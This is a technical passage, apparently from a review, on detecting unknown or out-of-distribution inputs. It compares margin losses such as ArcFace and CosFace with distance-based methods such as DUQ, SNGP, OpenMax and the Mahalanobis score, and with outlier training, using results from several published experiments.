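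Electrocardiograms provide a more direct comparison. In *Verification and Identification in ECG biometric on large-scale*, Scagnetto (2026) trained ArcFace networks to recognise patients from their recordings and tested them on about 20,000 other patients. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.305, the system wrongly matched 2.53% of pairs from different patients. With random feature directions in 512 dimensions, fewer than one pair in a trillion would reach that threshold. The random-direction calculation can identify a bad score, such as softmax confidence with two classes and a scale of 64, but it greatly overstates how well a cosine threshold works in practice.

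### Why face recognition discards the classifier

A face-recognition system usually has to recognise people who weren't in its training data. As Liu and colleagues explain in the SphereFace paper, a classifier can't assign those people to its training identities, so the system has to compare faces in feature space. The final layer, or head, has weight vectors only for the people in the training data, and engineers remove it after training.

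The network that remains at test time turns a photograph into a feature vector, usually called an embedding. To enrol someone, the system stores the embedding of their photograph, which requires no retraining. To check an identity, it computes the cosine between a new photograph's embedding and the stored one, and accepts the match if the cosine is above a threshold. To identify an unknown person, it ranks all the stored embeddings by their cosine with the new one, and can reject the person if the highest cosine is too low.

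Removing the head also saves space. One of Deng and colleagues' training sets contains 85,000 people, so a head trained on it holds about 43.5 million weights. At four bytes each, these take up 174 MB, more than the 160 MB ResNet-50 embedding network.

This use of margins requires photographs of a new person to lie close together and away from those of other people, but not to fall in empty space. The LFW angles suggest that they meet this requirement. Matching new people is still harder than classifying familiar ones. Scagnetto's network had almost perfect accuracy on its training patients, but for new patients the most similar stored recording belonged to the right person only 81.2% of the time.

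Part of the improvement attributed to the margin recovers accuracy lost through normalisation. On CFP-FP, which pairs frontal photographs with profiles, the ordinary softmax classifier reached 94.4% accuracy without normalisation. The cosine classifier, which normalises but has no margin, reached 89.8%, and ArcFace, which adds a margin, reached 95.6%.

An image classifier for a fixed list of animals normally keeps its classification head at test time because it has to name those animals. Training it with ArcFace may make the classes more compact, but without a rejection threshold, the classifier will still label every teapot as an animal.

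## Experiments with margin losses on unknown classes

A margin could still help a classifier reject unfamiliar inputs if it draws known features closer to their class centres without drawing in the unfamiliar ones. Testing this requires training the same network on the same data with and without the margin, applying the same detector to both, and repeating the training several times. Wang and colleagues used this kind of design, but not for angular margin losses such as ArcFace or CosFace. They trained ResNet-18 networks with cross-entropy and two specialised methods, five times each, and applied several scores to every network to separate the effect of the loss from that of the score.

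Few tests of ArcFace or CosFace appear to meet this standard. Most of the evidence comes from studies that changed both the score and the loss, or that used other losses meant to pull examples of the same class together.

### Unknown requests to a dialogue system

The closest thing to a controlled test is an older experiment on text, reported by Lin and Xu (2019) in *Deep Unknown Intent Detection with Margin Loss*. They wanted a dialogue system to detect when a user's intent, the kind of request being made, was missing from its training data. They trained a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions, with either ordinary softmax loss or CosFace (scale 30, margin 0.35). The datasets were SNIPS, with seven intents from different domains, and ATIS, with eighteen, all about air travel. Lin and Xu left some intents out of training, tested on all of them, and averaged the results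 of ten runs.

They used the local outlier factor (LOF) to detect unknown inputs for both losses. LOF finds the training features nearest to an input and divides the density of features around those neighbours by the density around the input. If the features are five times as dense around the neighbours, the factor is 5 and the input is probably unknown. Because LOF is a ratio, shrinking all the features by the same proportion doesn't change it. A margin can therefore improve this score only if it tightens the known classes more than it draws in the unknown inputs.

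The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of rejected inputs that are unknown with the share of unknown inputs that the system rejects. The percentages at the top are the shares of intents included in training.

| Loss and detector | SNIPS 25% | SNIPS 50% | SNIPS 75% | ATIS 25% | ATIS 50% | ATIS 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, confidence below 50% | 0.0 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 15.3 | 17.2 |
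| Softmax, confidence cut-off for each class | 72.8 | 65.7 | 61.8 | 63.6 | 63.3 | 38.7 |
| Softmax, LOF | 76.0 | 69.4 | 65.8 | 67.3 | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| CosFace, LOF | 79.2 | 84.1 | 78.8 | 69.6 | 63.4 | 39.6 |

Softmax confidence does badly in the first row because of the 50% cut-off. When only a quarter of SNIPS's seven intents are known, the classifier has at most two classes. The larger of two probabilities can't be below 50%, so the detector never rejects anything. With a cut-off fitted to each class, softmax confidence comes within 4 points of LOF on SNIPS.

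The last two rows differ only in the loss. On SNIPS, CosFace raised F1 by 3.2, 14.7 and 13.0 points. In two of these three settings, the loss mattered much more than the switch from class-specific cut-offs to LOF. On ATIS, CosFace added only 2.3, 1.6 and 0.7 points. Lin and Xu attribute the poor ATIS results to intents that are close in meaning, such as asking for a flight and asking for a flight number. This fits the earlier distinction between extrapolation and overlap, because a margin can't separate an unknown request from a known one if the network gives both nearly the same features.

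The experiment doesn't isolate the margin's effect, because CosFace also normalises the features and the class weight vectors. A cosine classifier without a margin, the control that Deng and colleagues used for faces, would have shown how much of the gain came from normalisation. Lin and Xu also don't report the variation between runs or accuracy on the known intents.

### Plankton species left out of training

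A more recent study tested ArcFace on images with a practical need for rejection. Automatic cameras that monitor plankton also photograph debris and species missing from the training set. Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, compared three methods on ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet:

- OpenMax trains an ordinary classifier, then lowers the scores of classes whose typical training examples lie far from the input, and gives the difference to an added "unknown" class.
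- ArcFace trains with an angular margin. At test time, the system compares an image with 100 stored examples of each known class and rejects it if the highest cosine is too low.
- Class Anchored Clustering (CAC) gives each class a fixed centre during training, pulls the class's images towards it, and rejects images that are far from every centre.

The zooplankton test had 12 training classes and the phytoplankton test had 40. The team repeated each test with five different choices of held-out classes. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage of known images that the system accepted and labelled correctly, and the second is the percentage of unknown images it rejected.

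| Dataset and cut-off | OpenMax | ArcFace | CAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zooplankton, one cut-off for all classes | 94.6 / 64.8 | 93.8 / 72.4 | 96.1 / 75.9 |
| Zooplankton, a cut-off for each class | 93.8 / 71.2 | 96.2 / 64.4 | 96.0 / 73.5 |
| Phytoplankton, one cut-off for all classes | 93.1 / 71.6 | 93.2 / 73.7 | 95.0 / 72.9 |
| Phytoplankton, a cut-off for each class | 93.3 / 67.1 | 92.2 / 80.1 | 93.3 / 70.2 |

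ArcFace rejected more unknown images than OpenMax in three of the four settings. But a system can always reject more unknown images by accepting fewer known ones, and changing the cut-off rule alone lowered ArcFace's rejection rate by 8.0 points on one dataset and raised it by 6.4 on the other. The third row is the fairest comparison, because ArcFace and OpenMax handled almost the same share of known images correctly. ArcFace rejected 2 points more of the unknown images there on average, which is weak evidence that it is better, since the standard deviation across the five sets of held-out classes was 7 points for OpenMax and 10 for ArcFace.

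The study also can't show that the margin caused any gain, because the ArcFace network used a different optimiser and score from the other two networks, and a much lower learning rate. Kareinen and colleagues wanted a method that works for plankton, and comparing complete systems makes sense for that purpose.

Their ArcFace settings were also very different from the usual ones for face recognition, with a scale of 2.39 instead of 64 and a margin of 0.95 radians (54 degrees) instead of 0.5. At that scale, softmax confidence would be a poor guide even for perfect features. If the class weight vectors are evenly spread, a feature vector pointing exactly along its class's weight vector gets 55% confidence with 12 classes and 23% with 40. The cosine comparison with stored images avoids this problem.

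### Other losses that pull classes together

The largest recent comparison of losses includes a margin, although not an angular one. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained ResNet-18 networks five times with each of four losses and tested them on OpenOOD, a standard set of near and far OOD benchmarks. One was triplet loss, which compares a training image with another image of its class and one of a different class:

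loss = max(0, d_same − d_other + 1),

where the two d's are squared distances in feature space. Suppose a cat is at a squared distance of 0.5 from another cat and 1.2 from a dog. The cat is already closer, but the loss is still 0.3 because the dog isn't farther away by the full margin of 1. This doesn't force a class to be compact. Squared distances of 100 and 101 also give a loss of zero.

Another was a prototype loss, which pulls features towards a learned centre for their class. The fourth, a ranking loss, isn't in the table because it doesn't directly test compactness. The OOD figures are AUROCs.

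| Training set | Measure | Cross-entropy | Prototype | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 94.95% | 95.06% | 93.56% |
| | Near OOD | 88.23% | 87.87% | 88.85% |
| | Far OOD | 90.98% | 91.28% | 92.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 77.10% | 78.18% | 69.00% |
| | Near OOD | 80.94% | 79.95% | 76.95% |
| | Far OOD | 80.46% | 79.85% | 80.50% |
| ImageNet-200 | Accuracy | 86.66% | 86.07% | 68.12% |
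| | Near OOD | 83.54% | 80.78% | 74.44% |
| | Far OOD | 91.16% | 89.73% | 84.70% |

Triplet loss helped slightly on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-200 it lowered accuracy by 18.5 points and near-OOD AUROC by 9.1 points. Genç and colleagues suggest that informative triplets become harder to find as the number of classes grows. They conclude that cross-entropy is the most reliable default among the four losses. They also note that they paired each loss with the score that suits it, so the results don't isolate the effect of the loss. The triplet networks used the distance to the nearest training image, and the cross-entropy networks used the entropy of the softmax probabilities.

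The prototype networks come closer to testing the loss alone, since their scores also came from class probabilities. Their logits are negative squared distances to the class centres, multiplied by a constant. As with the nearest-mean rule in neural collapse, the part that grows with distance from every centre cancels, so the prototype classifier has the same kind of unbounded confident regions as an ordinary classifier. Scoring by class probabilities may therefore have missed the benefit of compact classes. The pull towards class centres could have helped a detector that rejects inputs far from every centre, but the experiment didn't use one.

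Meyer and Drummond (2019) had better results with a distance-based loss in *The Importance of Metric Learning for Robotic Vision*. They trained VGG16 networks on half the classes in datasets of cars, flowers and birds, and treated the other half as unknown. Their loss places a Gaussian at the features of each training image and computes a class's probability from the Gaussians near the input's features. This pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, without a fixed margin.

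Their networks beat ordinary softmax networks by 5.0 points of AUROC on cars (90.1% against 85.1%), 5.2 on flowers and 5.8 on birds when entropy was the score for both. Replacing entropy with the distance to the nearest training feature changed AUROC by at most 0.2 points on each dataset. So the gain didn't depend on using a distance as the final score, although the two kinds of network still computed their class probabilities differently.

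### CIDER

CIDER, which Ming, Sun and colleagues presented in 2023, tests the compactness premise more directly, because its loss has separate terms for making classes compact and for moving them apart. It places the features and one prototype per class on a sphere of radius 1. The compactness term for an image of class y is

−log [ exp(z·μ_y/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z·μⱼ/τ) ],

where μⱼ is the prototype of class j and τ is a temperature. This is the loss of a cosine classifier with scale 1/τ and no margin. The dispersion term is the average over all classes i of

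log [ (1/(K − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(μᵢ·μⱼ/τ) ],

where K is the number of classes. With two classes and τ = 0.1, this term is 5 when the prototypes are 60 degrees apart and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes them apart even if it already classifies every image correctly. ArcFace has no such term, and separates class centres only as a side effect of lowering the correct class's logit.

At test time, CIDER rejects an input if its features are too far from the nearest training features. Ming and colleagues found that it detected OOD images better than supervised contrastive learning, which also pulls images of one class together, when both used a nearest-neighbour score. This supports the idea that class layout affects detection, but only when the features are trained for compactness and dispersion and scored by distance. It doesn't show that an angular margin would produce the same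 layout, or that the layout would make softmax confidence better at detecting OOD inputs.

### When tightening a class hides unknown inputs

The differences a network removes to make a class compact can explain the mixed results. Suppose the features of cats vary along two directions, with a standard deviation of 1 for coat pattern and 0.5 for pose. A third direction separates cats from dogs, and cats hardly vary along it. Training then shrinks the variation in coat pattern to a tenth of its size, because coat pattern doesn't help tell cats from dogs.

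One unfamiliar animal differs from the average cat only in its coat, by 4 units. Another has a coat and pose that vary as a cat's do, but lies 2 units away along the direction that separates cats from dogs. The table gives typical (root-mean-square) distances from the centre of the cat class.

| | Known cats | Unusual coat | Unusual along the cat–dog direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before shrinking | 1.12 | 4.03 | 2.29 |
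| After shrinking | 0.51 | 0.64 | 2.06 |

The cat class is now less than half its former size. The second animal was twice as far from the centre as a typical cat and is now four times as far, so a distance cut-off can detect it more easily. The first animal was 3.6 times as far as a typical cat and is now 1.3 times as far, because training has moved it towards the centre along with the cats.

A score that divides the distance along each direction by the variation among cats, as the Mahalanobis distance does, would still put the first animal 4 standard deviations from average. But it can't recover a difference that the network has removed completely. So a compactness loss should help most with unknown inputs that differ from the training classes in the ways those classes differ from one another, and it can hurt with inputs that differ in ways that don't help separate the training classes.

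### The cost to transfer

The same squeezing can make a network's features less useful for learning new categories. In 2021, Kornblith and colleagues compared several losses on ImageNet, including a cosine classifier without a margin. Many gave higher accuracy than ordinary softmax training and separated the classes more strongly, but their features worked worse when the researchers froze them and trained a new classifier for a different task. The choice of loss made little difference when they fine-tuned the whole network on the new task.

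Harun and colleagues, who found that layers with more neural collapse detect OOD inputs better but transfer worse, explain how a penalty can prevent the collapse. They use differential entropy, which measures how widely a set of points is spread. If every class shrinks to a point, the entropy falls without limit, so adding a reward for high entropy to the training loss keeps the classes from collapsing. To estimate it, they scale the features to length 1 and find each one's nearest neighbour in the training batch. The penalty is

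−(1/N) Σₙ log(distance from feature n to its nearest neighbour),

where N is the number of images in the batch. If all the nearest neighbours are 0.1 apart, the penalty is 2.3, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

They argue that no single set of features can be best for both detection and transfer, so their network uses different layers for the two. But the choice of loss isn't always a trade-off, because they also found that training with squared error was worse than training with cross-entropy at both.

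Margin losses are popular in face recognition because the features they produce transfer to new people, which seems to contradict this. One likely reason is that new people differ from one another in much the same ways as the people in training, so the network has already learned the features that distinguish them. A network trained to tell animals apart is less likely to keep the features that distinguish teapots. Kornblith et al. and Harun et al. studied transfer to new categories with other losses, so their results suggest that ArcFace-trained classifiers transfer less well to new categories but don't measure this directly.

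### Closed-set accuracy as a rival explanation

A new loss can also improve detection simply by making the network a better classifier. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC on held-out classes across several benchmarks. The methods they tested included ordinary softmax training and two versions of ARPL, a specialised method that learns a point representing what each class is not.

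Part of that correlation comes from mixing easy and hard datasets. A network trained on handwritten digits will probably score high on both measures, and one trained on small photographs of many objects will score lower on both, whatever the loss. The ImageNet results avoid this problem because every network had the same known classes. Across different architectures, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both.

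Vaze and colleagues then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing, and used the maximum logit as its score. This classifier matched or beat the best specialised methods on most of the standard benchmarks. ARPL also improved with the same training changes, but the difference between it and the ordinary classifier was negligible. Much of the specialised loss's apparent benefit had come from comparing it with a poorly trained baseline.

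Their theoretical explanation, however, doesn't carry over to margin losses. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, so they expect more accurate networks to be better calibrated, and therefore less confident about unfamiliar classes. (Calibration on known classes doesn't guarantee this, as the teapot example showed.) Suppose that 70% of the images with a certain feature vector are cats and 30% are dogs. Cross-entropy is lowest at 70% confidence in "cat". With CosFace's usual scale of 64 and margin of 0.35, the average loss is

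0.7 log(1 + exp(22.4 − d)) + 0.3 log(1 + exp(22.4 + d)),

where d is the cat logit minus the dog logit without the margin. This is lowest when d is about 22.7, where the test-time confidence is practically 100%. CosFace training therefore rewards extreme confidence even for images that are truly ambiguous, so better accuracy need not come with better calibrated confidence.

None of the experiments above fully controls for accuracy on known classes. Lin and Xu don't report it. Kareinen and colleagues do, and on both datasets CAC was more accurate than ArcFace, which was more accurate than OpenMax. The overall open-set F-score ranked the methods in the same order in three of their four settings. We would expect this if accuracy determined the result, but the F-score also counts mistakes on known classes, so it partly measures accuracy itself. Meyer and Drummond note that their loss had already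 outperformed softmax in ordinary classification on several datasets, so greater accuracy could explain some of their gain too.

Genç and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences in OOD detection. On CIFAR-100, the prototype networks were 1.1 points more accurate than the cross-entropy networks but had a lower AUROC on near and far OOD images. On CIFAR-10, triplet loss had the lowest accuracy and the highest near-OOD AUROC. A better control would be to train several cross-entropy networks to different levels of accuracy and compare each margin-trained network with one of the same accuracy.

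The choice of score needs the same care. Wang and colleagues found that the maximum logit and the energy score, which both depend on the feature norm, generally did best across OOD and open-set benchmarks. ArcFace and CosFace ignore the norm in training, and systems that use them usually compare only cosines at test time. But the network's feature vectors still have a norm, which a detector could use. As with LogitNorm, normalising in training and keeping the norm for detection might work better than discarding it. A comparison that scores ArcFace only by cosine and cross-entropy only by maximum logit can't test this.

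### Unknown people and pictures that aren't faces

Results from face recognition don't supply the missing evidence, because "open-set" there means only that the people in the test were absent from training. Koutsianos and colleagues compared ArcFace, CosFace and their own loss by training with the same recipe on 42 million photographs of 2 million people. Their main measure is the share of genuine matches that a system accepts when it wrongly accepts one in 10,000, or one in 100,000, comparisons between different people.

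Both photographs in each comparison show a face, so the verification score measures how well the network can tell people apart, including people it has never seen. It does not measure whether the network would reject an image of something else, such as a teapot. A face-recognition system usually detects and aligns a face before it computes an embedding, which should filter out most images without faces. If that step fails, the verification score does not indicate where the teapot's embedding will fall.

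Even for faces, a low error rate per comparison doesn't ensure that the system will reject strangers. Suppose a building has 10,000 enrolled people and the system wrongly accepts one comparison in 10,000. If the errors are independent, a stranger has a 63% chance of matching at least one enrolled person. With an error rate of one in 100,000, the chance is 9.5%.

The plankton data contain both kinds of unknown input. An unseen species is like an unknown person because it belongs to the same broad category as the training examples, while a bubble is more like a picture that isn't a face. Kareinen and colleagues held out different classes in each of five rotations, and the standard deviation of the zooplankton rejection rate across rotations was between 17 and 21 points for every method. This variation is larger than any difference between the losses, so the choice of unknown classes can matter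 more than whether the network was trained with a margin.

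## Accepting only inputs near the training data, and training on outliers

A detector's acceptance region is the set of feature vectors it assigns to a known class. With a cut-off on softmax confidence, this region is usually unbounded, however compact the class is. The toy classifier labels a feature vector at (20, 10) "cat" with practically 100% confidence, although its cat photograph is at (2, 1). A detector that accepts only vectors within 1 unit of (2, 1) would reject that vector, but it would still accept the teapot at (1.5, 0.5), which is 0.71 units from the cat.

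An engineer can set a boundary around the inputs a classifier accepts by measuring each input's distance from the training data, or can try to set one by training the network on examples of unfamiliar inputs.

### Radial basis networks

In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each training input contributes to the logits, and its contribution fades with distance. The logit of class k is

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²),

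where xₗ is a training input, αₖₗ is a learned weight and γ sets how quickly the contribution fades. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network becomes almost completely uncertain far from its training data. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input and K the number of classes. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all the training inputs, and let A be the largest such total. If

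r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

then the probability of every class is within ε of 1/K.

No exponential in the sum exceeds exp(−γr²), so any two logits differ by at most A exp(−γr²). The condition on r makes this difference at most log(1 + Kε). The odds between any two classes are therefore at most 1 + Kε to 1, which keeps each probability within ε of 1/K.

With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, confidence is at most 11% at every point more than 2.64 units from the training data. Making the weights ten times larger increases this distance only to 3.04 units. In an RBF network, all the logits shrink to zero as the distance grows. IsoMax also uses distances, but its logits keep growing in size, and the differences between them can stay large.

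The theorem measures distance between raw inputs, which for images means comparing pixel values. A photograph of a cat can be farther in pixel values from a slightly shifted copy of itself than from a plain grey square. Modern versions therefore measure distance between feature vectors, but then the guarantee covers only inputs that the network maps far from the training features. Hein and colleagues describe proving a similar result for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

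### DUQ

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, puts an RBF layer on top of a deep network. Each class c has a centroid e_c and its own weight matrix W_c, and its score is

K_c = exp(−‖W_c z − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where n is the number of values in the centroid and σ is a length scale. The highest score determines both the predicted class and the confidence. The scores don't have to sum to 1, so an input far from every centroid can score near zero for all the classes, which softmax can't express.

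*probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty estimation, sets σ to 0.1. With this setting, the score is 0.61 when the root-mean-square difference between the values of W_c z and the centroid is 0.1, and 0.01 when it is 0.3.

Earlier RBF networks were hard to train because their centroids were unstable and their loss stopped giving a useful training signal. DUQ sets each centroid to a moving average of its class's mapped features and trains each class's score as a separate yes-or-no prediction.

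This training pulls known inputs towards their centroids but doesn't control where unfamiliar inputs go. To keep the network from mapping them to the same place, van Amersfoort and colleagues add a penalty on the gradient of the summed scores with respect to the input:

λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)².

The penalty is two-sided, so it discourages gradients that are too small as well as too large. A penalty only on large gradients would let the network give every input the same features. In a test with two crescent-shaped classes, DUQ was confident only near the training points, but the results were much worse without the penalty or with a one-sided version.

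The researchers call their explanation for this speculative, because the penalty doesn't affect directions perpendicular to the gradient. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so at any such image the penalty leaves 3,071 directions in which the network could still ignore small changes.

They also give an example where sensitivity may be undesirable. Suppose an input has two features, x₁ and x₂, that both usually lie near zero, and the label depends only on the sign of x₁. Whether a detector should reject an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1000 depends on what x₂ represents. It probably should if x₂ is a medical measurement, but if x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. The training labels are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which features the network should ignore, and forcing it to respond to every change in the input can lower its accuracy.

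DUQ matched or beat ensembles at telling clothing from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 from SVHN, but it was harder to scale up. In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022), researchers couldn't train it to reasonable quality with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet until they replaced the gradient penalty, which they believed was the cause. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) presents another replacement, which builds limits on sensitivity into the network itself.

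### SNGP and distance preservation

Liu, Lin and Padhy (2020) argue in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that good uncertainty estimates require distance awareness, the ability to tell how far an input is from the training data. Their method, Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), changes the network in two ways to provide this awareness.

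It replaces the final linear layer with a Gaussian process, a model that predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. If the similarity fades with distance, then far from the training features the prediction returns to a default and the uncertainty rises to its maximum.

SNGP also limits the weights of the hidden layers. As *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains, this is meant to make the features bi-Lipschitz, which means that for some positive constants a and b,

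a‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖z − z′‖ ≤ b‖x − x′‖

for any two inputs x and x′ with features z and z′. The lower limit rules out feature collapse, because different inputs can't have the same features.

Residual layers make this possible. Each computes x + g(x), where g is the learned part. If g multiplies distances by at most c, and c is below 1, the layer multiplies them by between 1 − c and 1 + c. Spectral normalisation keeps c small by limiting how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. But the guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten layers could multiply a distance by as little as about 1/1000 or as much as about 58.

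A typical image network can't satisfy the lower limit everywhere. ResNet-18 turns a CIFAR image's 3,072 values into 512 features, and any continuous function that does this must give some different inputs the same features. Even perfect distance preservation might not help with near OOD inputs. If a photograph of an unknown bird species is closer in pixel values to a photograph of a known species than two photographs of the known species are to each other, preserving those distances won't distinguish the unknown species.

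SNGP was competitive with ensembles on image and language tasks and outperformed other single-network methods. But the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats a warning from Postels and colleagues that the reliability of such methods depends on the architecture and training.

### OpenMax

OpenMax leaves the trained network alone and adjusts its logits. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, designed it to limit open space risk, the share of the claimed space that lies far from known data. It works as follows:

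1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the correctly classified training images.
2. Measure how far those images lie from their class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances.
3. For a new image, use the distance from each of the ten highest-scoring classes to estimate the probability that the image is an outlier for that class.
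4. Reduce each of those logits according to its outlier probability, with larger reductions for higher-ranked classes, and give the total removed to an added "unknown" class.
5. Apply softmax, and reject the image if "unknown" wins or the highest probability is too low.

Suppose the teapot, with logits 3, −0.5 and −2.5, has an 80% chance of being an outlier for "cat". If we adjust only the cat logit and ignore the ranking, OpenMax moves 2.4 of its 3 points to "unknown". The new probabilities are 81% for "unknown" and 13% for "cat", so the detector rejects the teapot. (The formula printed in the paper has the Weibull term the wrong way round and would leave distant images unadjusted. The paper's text describes the version given here.)

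Bendale and Boult expected this to work because the logits of related classes tend to rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits of whales and other sharks. An image evolved to score high as a hammerhead usually lacks this pattern, so its logit vector is far from the class average.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet with 50,000 images from known ImageNet classes, 15,000 from 360 unknown classes and 15,000 fooling images. It handled 3,450 more images (4.3% of the test set) correctly than softmax with its best cut-off. Half of the unfamiliar images were fooling images, on which OpenMax did especially well, so the gain on ordinary photographs may be smaller. They say it can miss unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, which is why they kept the confidence cut-off in the last step.

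"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" proves that OpenMax limits open space risk, but the proof uses distance between logit vectors. OpenMax's acceptance region is therefore unbounded in feature-space directions that leave every logit unchanged.

### Mahalanobis distance and its normalised version

The Mahalanobis score measures distances in the feature space itself. Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed it in 2018. For each class c it uses the average feature vector μ_c, together with a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all the classes, that records how much the features vary in each direction around their class averages. The squared distance from z to class c is

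d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

and the detector rejects an input if even the smallest of these is above a cut-off. The acceptance region is a set of identical ellipsoids, one around each class average, so it is bounded in every direction of feature space. This assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same spread.

Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that these assumptions hold for some networks and fail badly for others. On the NINCO test set, the score had an FPR95 of 31.3% with one vision transformer and 58.2% with SwinV2-B, although SwinV2-B was the more accurate ImageNet classifier. They traced the difference to feature norms. In a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, vectors have nearly the same norm. With 1,024 independent features of mean 0 and variance 1, for example, the typical norm is 32, with a standard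 deviation of about 0.7. SwinV2-B's norms varied far more than they would under its fitted Gaussians, both within and between classes.

An example with two classes shows how this can hurt detection. One class has features of length 10 with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and the other has features of length 40 with a standard deviation of 4. Their average variance is 8.5, so the shared standard deviation is 2.9. A vector 5 units to the side of the first class's average is 5 standard deviations away using that class's own standard deviation, but only 1.7 using the shared one.

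In SwinV2-B, inputs with short feature vectors appeared close to the training data and those with long ones appeared far from it, whether or not they were OOD. This explains why the Mahalanobis score often fails to flag plain black or single-coloured images as OOD, since they activate few features and so have short feature vectors.

Müller and Hein's fix is to divide every feature vector by its length before estimating the averages and the covariance. In the example, both classes then have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and the stray vector is about 4.5 standard deviations to the side. Dividing by length consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks, and one network reached an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO.

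Normalising also removes any upper limit on the length of the vectors a detector accepts, so a detector that accepts z also accepts 1,000z. Like PostMax, it can worsen detection in networks that give unfamiliar images short vectors.

### Nearest neighbours, and what each score assumes

A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance from z to the closest training features, or to the k-th closest. It doesn't assume any particular class shape, so it can handle a class that forms several clusters. The vectors are often scaled to length 1 first, which affects the acceptance region as it does in Müller and Hein's method. Müller and Hein report that their score outperforms cosine-based ones.

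| Score | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Distance from the mapped features to each class centroid | Each class forms one compact cluster, and the network keeps unfamiliar inputs out of it |
| SNGP | Similarity of z to the training features | Distances between feature vectors reflect distances between inputs |
| OpenMax | Distance between logit vectors | Unfamiliar inputs have unusual combinations of logits |
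| Mahalanobis | Distance from z to each class average, scaled by the shared covariance | Each class is Gaussian, with the same spread as the others |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance from z to the closest training features | Known inputs have close neighbours, and all directions matter equally |

None of the five can separate inputs that share a feature vector, because each is computed from z. DUQ and SNGP try to prevent this overlap by changing how the network produces z, but if it still occurs, their output layers can't separate the inputs either.

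### When distance scores beat softmax

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. For each setting, they ranked the scores and identified the group statistically tied for best, because small differences between leading methods can be noise.

On VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, the energy score, maximum logit and NNGuide (which uses the nearest training features) were consistently in the top group for near OOD images. For images farther from the training data, the best methods were NNGuide, fDBD (which measures the distance to the decision boundaries) and CTM (which measures the cosine between z and the typical features of a class). CTM did especially well on TinyImageNet, where the network was close to neural collapse, so the features of known images pointed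 almost exactly along their class averages.

CTM was less useful for a fine-tuned vision transformer, whose classes had collapsed less. The most consistent scores were GradNorm, which uses the size of a gradient, and a kernel version of principal component analysis, which measures how badly the main patterns of variation in the training features reconstruct z. The researchers don't highlight the plain Mahalanobis distance for either network. They warn that the transformer's pretraining data may have included some of the OOD categories.

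So a distance score can beat one based on the logits, but mostly when the unfamiliar images differ broadly from the training data. Consistent with this, switching to a distance score didn't help with Yang and colleagues' held-out classes or Lang and colleagues' closely related species.

How well a detection method works also depends on the kind of image. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite OpenMIBOOD, a medical imaging benchmark of 14 datasets, where scores based on features usually beat those based on probabilities. Methods that worked well on ordinary photographs often failed on the medical images.

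Rashid and colleagues' results show that a method can detect far OOD inputs well but do poorly on ordinary ones. They used Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) as a baseline, which fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and rejects inputs where the combined density is low. According to *probly*, DDU normally adds spectral normalisation, but Rashid and colleagues fitted the Gaussians to their standard networks. For all five training sets, DDU had an FPR95 of 0% on uniform noise multiplied by 10,000. On inputs in the normal range, it did better than softmax confidence for four training sets but much worse for handwritten digits, with an FPR95 of 47.7% compared with 10.9% for softmax confidence.

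### Training for low confidence on noise

The other approach is to train the network to give outliers low confidence. Hein and colleagues tried two versions. CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation) adds noise images to each training batch and penalises the log of the network's highest class probability on them. Half the noise comes from shuffling the pixels of training images and half is uniform noise. The researchers blur all of it, then restore the contrast.

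ACET (adversarial confidence enhanced training) searches for changes to each noise image, of up to 0.3 per pixel, that raise the network's confidence, then penalises the confidence on the changed image. The table gives the mean confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
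| Noise changed to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
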